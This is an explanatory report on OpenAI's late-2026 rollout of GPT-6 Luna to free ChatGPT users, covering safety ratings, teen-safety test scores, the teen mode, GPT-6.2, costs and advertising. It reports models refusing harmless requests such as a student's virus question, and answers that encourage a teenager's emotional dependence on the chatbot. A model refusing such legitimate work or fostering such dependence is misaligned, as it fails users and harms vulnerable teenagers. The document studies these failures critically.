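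In late November, OpenAI began giving subscribers GPT-6.2, which reportedly broke its safety rules much less often than GPT-6. Users on the Free and Go plans had not received it by early December.

### What a High rating means on a free plan

According to the same press reports, OpenAI rated both October models High, but not Critical, in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. These ratings describe what a model could help someone do if nothing stopped it. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is High in biology and chemistry if it could give real help to a person with basic training who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. A model that is High in cybersecurity could remove obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. Astra reached the higher Critical level in cybersecurity.

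The free plan probably had a High-rated model before October. OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, that it was treating Sol, Terra and Luna as High in both areas. A month later, it made an updated version of that Luna model the free default. OpenAI has previously used "treating" as a precaution for models that it could not show had crossed the threshold, so the rating doesn't prove that Luna could guide a beginner through making a weapon.

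OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, checks conversations as they happen and monitors for misuse. It warns that the GPT-5.6 models may refuse some higher-risk biology and cybersecurity requests or put them through additional checks, and that this occasionally affects legitimate users. For instance, a model might refuse a harmless question about a virus from a biology student on the free plan. OpenAI adapts the safeguards to each model's abilities, so Luna and Sol may have the same rating but different protections.

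Offering a High-rated model without payment makes misuse a little easier. Someone who loses a free account can open another for free, and OpenAI knows less about users who have never given it a payment card. But a $20 subscription would do little to deter a determined attacker, and it would also give them access to a larger model.

The number of users is a bigger concern. If free users send ten times as many dangerous requests as subscribers, safeguards with the same failure rate on both plans will fail ten times as often on Free. A model for more than a billion people needs very reliable safeguards, even if it is less capable than the paid one.

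### How OpenAI tests answers for teenagers

Dedicated tests for users under 18 first appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August update. Teenagers need separate tests because OpenAI's rules for them are stricter. A romantic scene in a short story that is acceptable for an adult user may break the rules for a 14-year-old.

OpenAI ran the August tests at the lowest reasoning setting. That setting is probably a fair match for ordinary free use, since most everyday questions don't need the Think button. The tests are less informative about how the model responds when a teenager presses Think, because longer reasoning may help it detect a risk it would otherwise miss.

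Each score is the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the two reported declines, also expressed as failures.

| Under-18 test | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna | Failures per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.927 | 0.734 | From about 7 to 27 |
| Sexual content | 0.984 | 0.904 | From about 2 to 10 |

Emotional reliance means an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. Suppose a 14-year-old writes that ChatGPT is the only one who understands her and that she has stopped seeing her friends. A good answer would be kind and encourage her to talk to someone she trusts. An answer would fail if it agreed that nobody else understood her and promised always to be there.

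GPT-6 Luna failed about 3.6 times as often as its predecessor on the emotional-reliance test and six times as often on the sexual-content test, so the decline looks larger in failure rates than in scores. The emotional-reliance result is more worrying because more than a quarter of the answers failed.

### How much the two declines mean

Failures are much more common in these tests than in teenagers' ordinary conversations with Luna, because OpenAI builds its challenging tests from the kinds of conversation its models had handled badly, as it explained in earlier system cards. If one in every 1,000 conversations with teenagers were as hard as the test prompts, 100,000 conversations would include 100 hard ones. The older model would fail about 7 of those and the newer one about 27. The real proportion of hard conversations could be much higher or lower.

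However, the difficulty of the prompts doesn't explain the decline. GPT-5.6 Luna, a similarly small and cheap model, complied with the policy in more than 98% of its answers on sexual content.

Chance is a possible explanation only if the tests were small. With 100 prompts per model, chance would almost never produce a gap as large as the one in emotional reliance, but it would produce one as large as the gap in sexual content about once in 30 comparisons. That is rarer than the usual cutoff for statistical significance, one in 20, but OpenAI tests many kinds of content, and each added comparison makes it more likely that at least one will show a decline by luck. With several hundred prompts, luck would be an unlikely explanation for either result.

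OpenAI also warned in August against comparing scores from different system cards. The company may change the prompts or how it grades answers, which can give the same model a different score.

One possible cause is that OpenAI tuned the October models for everyday conversation. A model trained to sound warm and attentive may also be more likely to act as a lonely teenager's closest friend. This is a guess, and it fits the decline on emotional reliance better than the one on sexual content.

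A pass rate also doesn't measure how serious each failure was. An answer that doesn't mention a trusted adult may count the same as one that encourages a child to withdraw from their family. Tests of single answers can miss gradual changes, since attachment usually develops over many messages. The October card includes mental-health tests in which a simulated user keeps pressing the model throughout a conversation, which is closer to how a dependent relationship would form.

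### Protections outside the model

ChatGPT also has protections for teenagers besides those in the model. On 18 August, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens as the default for users it identifies as 13 to 17. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) describes tighter restrictions on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sexual content. Parents with linked accounts could already receive alerts in a narrow set of high-risk situations, and OpenAI extended these to eating disorders. The alerts share limited information, and parents cannot read the conversations.

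The teen version also must not suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. This rule addresses much of what the emotional-reliance test measures. The reported decline on that test still matters despite the new protections, because a rule like this depends heavily on the model following it.

All these protections depend on OpenAI recognising that a user is under 18. If the company mistakes a teenager for an adult, the teenager gets the adult rules, however well the model does on under-18 tests.

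Elgan considered the teen version an admission that OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot less harmful and chooses not to do so for adults. This argument is stronger for features that benefit nobody, such as a chatbot pretending to love a vulnerable user, than for restrictions on subjects like violence or sex. Adults may have good reasons to discuss those subjects, for example in fiction or when seeking medical advice, and a rule that suits a 13-year-old would get in their way.

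Outside testers found serious faults in the teen version. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The institute, which belongs to the children's media organisation Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch. It called on OpenAI to pause marketing the product and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe for them.

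ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but other protections failed and some got worse after the launch. The testers received no parental alerts when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent.

*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) gave examples from the same tests. A tester posing as a 13-year-old talked about harming herself for 15 minutes without triggering an alert. On another account, half an hour of conversation that included a stated intention to plan a suicide also triggered no alert. Some conversations about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder lasted an hour.

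Deciding when to send an alert is difficult, because a system that reported every dark remark would frighten parents and lead teenagers to keep quiet. But an explicit statement about planning a suicide clearly warrants an alert. The tests are good evidence that the alerts can miss obvious danger, though a dozen or so new accounts are too few to estimate how often. The accounts' lack of history may also have affected the results.

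The institute published its assessment on 7 October, the day before GPT-6 was due to reach free users, so it did not test GPT-6 Luna on the free plan. It found that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, which does not contradict Luna's lower score on sexual content because the models and prompts were different. The alerts could keep failing under a new model because they also depend on the system that decides when to contact a parent.

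OpenAI made further changes after the rollout. Its *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum to the GPT-6 Luna system card for an update on 29 October, and its *Safety* news page lists a community safety report from the next day, with new protections for teenagers. The Luna update may have applied only to the version in Work and Codex, since OpenAI has often kept separate versions for those modes. If it also covered Chat, the launch scores may no longer apply to the model free users have.

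### GPT-6.2 reaches the paid plans

GPT-6.2 began reaching Chat on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans around 23 November. *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) reported that it was a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for Chat and improved at understanding images, following instructions and researching on the web. The article appeared just after midnight UTC on 24 November, which was the afternoon of 23 November in California.

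In the reported results, GPT-6.2 followed OpenAI's policies in 91–94% of challenging conversations, compared with 77–80% for GPT-6. The failure rate fell by more than half, from 20–23% to 6–9%. GPT-6.2 also did better on teen safety.

Part of that improvement could come from how OpenAI chose the conversations. If it chose ones that GPT-6 had handled badly, almost any new model would look better on them, even one that made just as many mistakes elsewhere. Conversations that neither model had influenced would give a fairer comparison.

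OpenAI published a separate safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November. It covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the two sizes that OpenAI offers in Work and Codex. The results may not apply to the version tuned for Chat, especially on emotional or sensitive messages.

The update does not cover everything that subscribers use in Chat. The table follows OpenAI's help article from early December.

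| Plan | GPT-6.2 in Chat | What stays on another model |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | No | Everyday answers and Think, both on Luna |
| Plus | Instant, Medium and High | GPT-5.6 Sol, if the user selected it |
| Pro and Business | Instant to Extra High | GPT-6 Pro; GPT-5.6 Sol, if selected |
| Enterprise | Instant to Extra High, where available | GPT-6 Pro; GPT-5.6 Sol, if selected; workspaces still waiting for the update |

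Subscribers whose menu includes GPT-6.2 get it by choosing "Latest". In early December, people with the older menu still got GPT-6 when they chose "Latest". The new Chat scores do not apply to answers from GPT-6 Pro.

### Free users and the risk of harm

OpenAI gave the safer update to paying users first. Its December help article lists GPT-6.2 only as an option in the model menu and Luna as the model for Free and Go users. The GPT-6.2 system card does not cover any Luna model. The 29 October Luna update may have given free users some safety improvements, but it came before GPT-6.2 and is not known to match its safety.

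This order does not show that free users were harmed more. GPT-6's score of 77–80% is most likely for Sol, the model that subscribers had been using. Luna could have done better or worse in the same conversations. Luna's under-18 scores can't show which, because they come from narrower tests with different prompts.

The comparison is harder still because it is unclear which Luna model free users have. If OpenAI's help pages are right, free accounts were still on GPT-5.6 Luna in December, and that model had the better reported under-18 scores. If the October announcement is right, free users had the model that did worse, unless a later update had corrected the October decline.

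A difference in test scores would not translate directly into a difference in harm, because harm also depends on how often people have dangerous conversations, whether other safeguards intervene and what people do afterwards. Free users might have more of these conversations in total because they outnumber subscribers, even if each person's risk is the same.

A fair comparison would test the current free model and GPT-6.2 on the same conversations and report results for teenagers separately. To measure actual harm, researchers would also need to know how often serious incidents occur on each plan, adjusted for users' ages and how much they use ChatGPT. Without that adjustment, a plan with more teenagers could look more dangerous even if its model were equally safe.

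## What the rollout suggests about OpenAI's strategy

OpenAI probably gave free users a GPT-6 model so soon after subscribers because GPT-6 Luna was cheap to run, quite possibly cheaper than the model it was due to replace. Advertising gave OpenAI a reason to want more free conversations, and the company hopes that some free users will subscribe later. The release fits OpenAI's stated mission of benefiting everyone, but many other decisions would fit it equally well. Competition put pressure on OpenAI's prices over the summer, but there is little sign that it determined the October timing.

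Several of these explanations can be true at once. The table shows what each one predicts.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Mission of broad benefit | Free users get improvements even where OpenAI earns nothing from them |
| Advertising and shopping | OpenAI encourages free users to chat more, especially about things they might buy |
| Conversion to paid plans | Free users sample something better and meet limits that a subscription removes |
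| Cheaper computation | Free users get a new model once it is cheap, while expensive models stay on paid plans |
| Competition | OpenAI improves the free plan when rivals do, or when its own growth slows |

### Users, revenue and losses

OpenAI announced on 31 July that its models had more than a billion active users. It had expected to reach that number earlier in the year, but faced more competition than before, according to US media reports summarised by CTV News. TechSpot noted that OpenAI had not said whether the figure was weekly or monthly. By the end of August, OpenAI was describing it as weekly.

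The figure of 1.2 billion weekly users dates from OpenAI's DevDay conference on 29 September, as 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026) reported the next day. GPT-6 had not yet reached ordinary conversation on the Free plan, so the October rollout cannot explain the growth. The unlimited text chats introduced in August might explain some of it, since OpenAI added about 100 million weekly users in the five months to the end of July and about 200 million in the next two. The start of the school year could also have contributed.

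Most of these people pay nothing, and OpenAI loses money. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent roughly two dollars for every dollar it earned. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, put annualised revenue at about $50 billion in late November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI said its revenue was "rapidly growing". Annualised revenue projects a recent pace over a whole year, so it can exceed the roughly $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected for 2026.

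OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and AskFuzz reported that it had filed confidentially to do so in the US. SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026) that the company faces growing pressure to justify a valuation of $852 billion. Gizmodo mentioned a reported goal of more than $1 trillion in *OpenAI Claims We're in the 'AGI Era' With Release of GPT-6 Astra*.

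Investors might welcome a larger audience, but they would also want smaller losses. Giving free users a new model that is cheap to run helps OpenAI grow its audience without adding much to its losses.

### OpenAI's stated mission

When OpenAI launched its largest model in September, it cited its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The forum announcement *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* said Astra was "rolling out in phases to everyone". Three months later, Free and Go users still did not have Astra in Chat.

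The best evidence for this explanation is that OpenAI scheduled GPT-6 Luna for free users worldwide, including in countries where it did not yet sell ads. A company interested only in immediate income could have started with the countries where free users earned it money.

OpenAI kept its better models for paying users and later gave the reportedly safer GPT-6.2 to subscribers first, which is evidence against the idea that it put broad benefit first. A company that cared only about broad benefit would have had good reason to start with free users, the largest group, particularly for a safety improvement. OpenAI might not have been able to afford that, so the choice doesn't show that it is insincere about its mission.

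OpenAI uses its mission to justify very different decisions. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes lower prices for business customers as putting the company's commitment to the mission into practice. OpenAI has also presented advertising as a way of expanding access. If the mission can justify free access, business discounts and ads, it does little to explain why free users got this model in this particular week.

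### What a thousand free chats might cost

OpenAI does not publish what a free conversation costs it. Its API prices for developers give a rough idea, and are more useful for comparing models than for estimating the actual bill. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

- Each chat consists of four questions and four answers.
- ChatGPT sends the model an average of 3,000 tokens with each question, including OpenAI's instructions and the conversation so far.
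- The model produces 500 tokens per answer, including any reasoning.
- Nobody searches the web, uploads a file, creates an image or speaks to ChatGPT, and OpenAI gives no discount for repeated text.

A thousand such chats would use 12 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens. With GPT-6 Luna, the input would cost $1.20 and the output $1.00 at the prices OpenAI charged around the end of September.

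| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | 1,000 chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, at launch in July | $1.00 | $6.00 | $24.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, from 30 July | $0.20 | $1.20 | $4.80 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $2.20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $44.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | $220.00 |

OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, so they don't measure what it spends to run its models. It may make a profit on each token or sell some models at a loss to attract developers. The version of Luna tuned for Chat may also cost more or less to run than the one developers use.

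The amounts also depend heavily on the assumptions. If ChatGPT sent 15,000 tokens with every question, a thousand Luna chats would cost $7. But much of that text would be the same instructions each time, and OpenAI charges developers a tenth of the normal input price for repeated text. If nine tenths of the input qualified for that discount, the total would fall back to about $2.

On any of these assumptions, Sol costs 20 times as much as Luna and Astra 100 times as much. If 1.1 billion people on Free and Go each had ten chats a week, a year of those chats at list prices would cost about $1.3 billion with GPT-6 Luna and about $25 billion with GPT-6 Sol, half of OpenAI's annualised revenue. This is a strong reason not to give free users the subscribers' model. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the later GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 for input and $40 for output, which would lower the cost of a thousand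 chats only to $176.

GPT-6 Luna is also less than half the price of GPT-5.6 Luna in this example. If OpenAI's costs fell similarly, moving free users to the new model would have saved money. Intelligent UI might reduce the saving, because an interactive answer may need more tokens than a paragraph. But even if every answer were twice as long, a thousand chats would cost $3.20, compared with $4.80 for ordinary answers from the older model.

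This is a small reason to believe that free users did get GPT-6 Luna, even though the December help pages name its predecessor. It would be odd for OpenAI to keep hundreds of millions of people on an older model that cost more to run, unless the new one had serious faults.

The August change fits the same pattern. OpenAI announced unlimited free text with Luna a week after it cut Luna's API price by 80% on 30 July.

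OpenAI attributed the price cuts to better models and more efficient software, but the savings it quantified are much smaller than 80%. Software work had reduced the cost of running GPT-5.6 Sol by 20%, and other experiments had made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Together, those changes would lower costs by roughly 30%. Other improvements may account for the rest of the cut, or OpenAI may have accepted a lower profit on Luna.

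Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, also points to Jalapeño, the first chip OpenAI has designed to run its models. In tests on three public models, it produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt at its peak as the commercial systems OpenAI compared it with. Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said the company planned to start installing the chip by the end of the year, so it probably played no part in the October rollout. She did not say whether it would serve free users, but a saving on every token would matter most for users who bring in little revenue per conversation.

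Low cost is a better explanation for free text than for other free features. OpenAI charges developers $10 for 1,000 web searches, so a single search costs more than four times as much as the Luna text in a chat. A minute of conversation with GPT-Live, its main voice model, costs $0.05, about as much as 23 of these text chats. Free users get a smaller voice model by default, so their conversations probably cost less per minute. These prices may help explain why OpenAI removed the limit on typing but kept limits on voice and other tools.

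### Advertising on Free and Go

OpenAI announced the ads on Free and Go in January and launched them in the United States in February. They appear below the answer under a "sponsored" label. Engadget explained that someone asking how to make a Caesar salad might see an ad for salad dressing. OpenAI says it does not show ads in conversations about sensitive subjects such as personal health.

The business grew quickly. The first figure comes from Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026), the August figures from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and the last two from Friar's remarks in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

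| Date in 2026 | Annualised ad revenue | Where OpenAI sold ads |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | More than $100 million | United States |
| 31 August | $1 billion | More than 40 countries |
| Before the holiday shopping season | $2 billion | 83 or 89 countries |
| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | $3 billion | 83 or 89 countries |

After the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, OpenAI added the UK in the summer, followed by markets including Mexico and Brazil. Advertisers in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa could buy ads directly from 31 August.

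The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported in October that ChatGPT ads had expanded from 63 countries to 83. The new total is more likely to be 89, which is the sum of 63 and 26 and the number in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). OpenAI also had more than 100,000 advertisers by October, up from 20,000 in late August.

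The $3 billion figure is the least reliable guide to a normal year, because Friar gave it just after one of the busiest shopping days. The earlier pace of $2 billion was about 4% of OpenAI's annualised revenue, or roughly $1.80 a year for each of the same 1.1 billion people. A Plus subscriber in the US pays $240 a year, as much as about 130 of those users bring in through ads.

Even so, $1.80 might cover a free user's text chats for a year. At the list prices above, ten chats a week would cost about $1.15 per person per year with Luna and about $23 with Sol. If those assumptions are roughly right, ad revenue can pay for free chats with Luna, the small model, but would cover less than a tenth of the cost of the same chats with Sol, the subscribers' model. Ad revenue would also have to cover searches, images and everything else free users do.

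OpenAI's executives connect free access with advertising. The August announcement describes an "advertising-supported free tier", and Friar wrote a week later that free access with ads helps people discover where AI is useful.

Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, was less sure that the business was succeeding. AskFuzz quoted him as calling the $1 billion milestone "incredibly impressive and terribly disappointing", because it suggested that OpenAI would fall well short of its target of $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026.

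The later figures support that prediction. If OpenAI had earned at an annual pace of $1 billion from February to August, $2 billion from September to November and $3 billion in December, the year's total would be about $1.3 billion. The real figure is probably lower, because the business started far below the $1 billion pace.

MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) noted that advertising agencies had been discussing poor results from ChatGPT ads days before the August announcement. OpenAI countered with an online shop that earned three times what it spent on ads over 28 days. OpenAI chose that example, so it is weak evidence of a typical advertiser's results.

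In *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, Battelle (2026), who wrote a history of Google's rise, believes OpenAI hopes for a similar outcome but does not think the company is repeating that rise exactly. In October, The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* described OpenAI's ad business as no longer the afterthought it had at times seemed.

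### Shopping, bank accounts and GPT-6

OpenAI released two features related to spending in the week before GPT-6. On 1 October it added a button that lets people use a selfie to see how clothes and accessories would look on them, and a way to save products for later. The next day it extended Finances to Free and Go users in the US, who can connect their bank accounts and ask about their savings, spending and investments.

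The timing fits an advertising strategy, since both features encourage people to talk to ChatGPT about money shortly before the holidays. Intelligent UI, which can compare products side by side, could also help. OpenAI has said it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with ChatGPT users, which might eventually include interactive ads.

But the features were also meant for people who don't see ads. OpenAI did not restrict the clothing feature to particular plans, and Plus and Pro subscribers already had Finances. In November it gave its most ambitious shopping feature, ChatGPT Wallet, only to Pro subscribers in the US. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), Wallet lets a dot, one of OpenAI's continuously running agents, pay for something after the user approves the shop, the items and the total. In the same notes, OpenAI introduced Business Hub, where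 companies can connect their product lists to ChatGPT.

OpenAI may be testing purchases on a small group before offering them more widely. It does not say in these notes whether it earns a commission on the purchases, so the effect on its revenue is unclear.

Finances also raises the privacy question of whether ads can draw on users' bank data. OpenAI says its ad system uses the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, may use context from the rest of their ChatGPT activity. OpenAI doesn't specify in its ad announcement or its note on Finances whether that includes connected bank data. It says that advertisers cannot see private conversations and that ads do not influence answers. According to EconoTimes, a separate system chooses the ads.

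Ads explain the August change better than the October one. Removing the text limit gave OpenAI more conversations to show ads beside. A new model adds conversations only if people like it enough to use ChatGPT more, and OpenAI could have shown the same ads beside answers from GPT-5.6 Luna.

### Turning free users into subscribers

Even a small increase in subscriptions would be worth a lot. If another 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users bought Plus at the US price, OpenAI's revenue would rise by about $2.9 billion a year, nearly as much as its entire ad business would bring in at its Cyber Monday pace. If they bought Go at the US price instead, the increase would be about $1.2 billion. Actual revenue would be lower because the plans are cheaper in some countries.

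A year earlier, in October 2025, about 4% of ChatGPT's weekly users paid for Plus or Pro (a reported 35 million of 800 million), according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. The proportion may be quite different now.

Friar says subscriptions let customers "spend more as they find more value". She cites an OpenAI study in which people on individual plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, and had tried about twice as many kinds of task. This supports the idea that people find more uses over time, but it is weaker evidence that they then pay. Friar also does not say how the study treated people who had stopped using ChatGPT. If it left them out, some of the increase could come from light users leaving.

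The design of the Free plan only partly supports this explanation. Its limit of three uploads a day would encourage a student with a folder of lecture notes to pay. But in August OpenAI removed the text limit, which had probably been the most familiar reason to upgrade. Free users have also lost the limited access to the subscribers' model that they had under GPT-5. Someone who has only used Luna may blame a bad answer on ChatGPT as a whole, rather than conclude that a $20 plan would do better.

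OpenAI's revenue also shows no sudden increase in subscriptions after the rollout. Annualised revenue was roughly the same in late November as in late September, and GPT-6 arrived in Chat between those dates. This figure combines subscriptions with sales to businesses and developers, so a fall elsewhere could hide a rise in Plus subscriptions. Two months may also be too short for free users to find the limits of a new model.

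### What Go is for

Because Go has the same model as Free, it makes most sense as a way to charge people who mainly want to use tools.

Ads make Go worth more to OpenAI than the subscription fee alone. A subscriber paying the US price brings in $96 a year, over 50 times the average ad revenue per user estimated above, and may still see ads. Combining a low fee with ads could also work well in countries where few people can afford Plus and advertisers pay less for each viewer. Go costs less than $8 a month in some countries, and in October OpenAI began accepting MoMo payments in Vietnam for Go, Plus and Pro.

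OpenAI could make Go more attractive to people who only type questions by giving Go a better model, removing its ads or restoring a text limit on Free. By early December it had done none of these, which suggests either that enough people buy Go for its tools or that Go is no longer central to how OpenAI plans to sell subscriptions.

### Competition from other free assistants

Free users who are unhappy with ChatGPT can easily try Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude or Meta AI, which are also available for free. Google introduced interactive answers with Gemini 3 almost a year before Intelligent UI, giving OpenAI a reason to offer something similar. Google and Meta, unlike Anthropic, also have large advertising businesses that can help pay for free AI.

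It is harder to say whose free plan is best. The companies often change their free models and limits, and Engadget noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published exact limits for free accounts. A useful test would be to ask all four free assistants the same questions on the same day and record how much use each one allowed.

The evidence of competition over prices is stronger. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) linked the July cuts to competition with Anthropic, customers who cared more about price, and cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download and run. Abdullahi's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had been considering price cuts for weeks, and warned that lower prices could reduce OpenAI's profit margins.

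Those reports are about developers and businesses, not people choosing a free chatbot. But pressure to make Luna cheaper for developers may have affected free users indirectly, since it also gives OpenAI a reason to make Luna cheaper to run in ChatGPT.

Slower growth could explain why OpenAI made the Free plan more generous in August. Days earlier, it had reached a billion users, later than it had hoped. But slower growth is a poor explanation for what OpenAI did in October, because by then ChatGPT had added about 200 million weekly users in two months.
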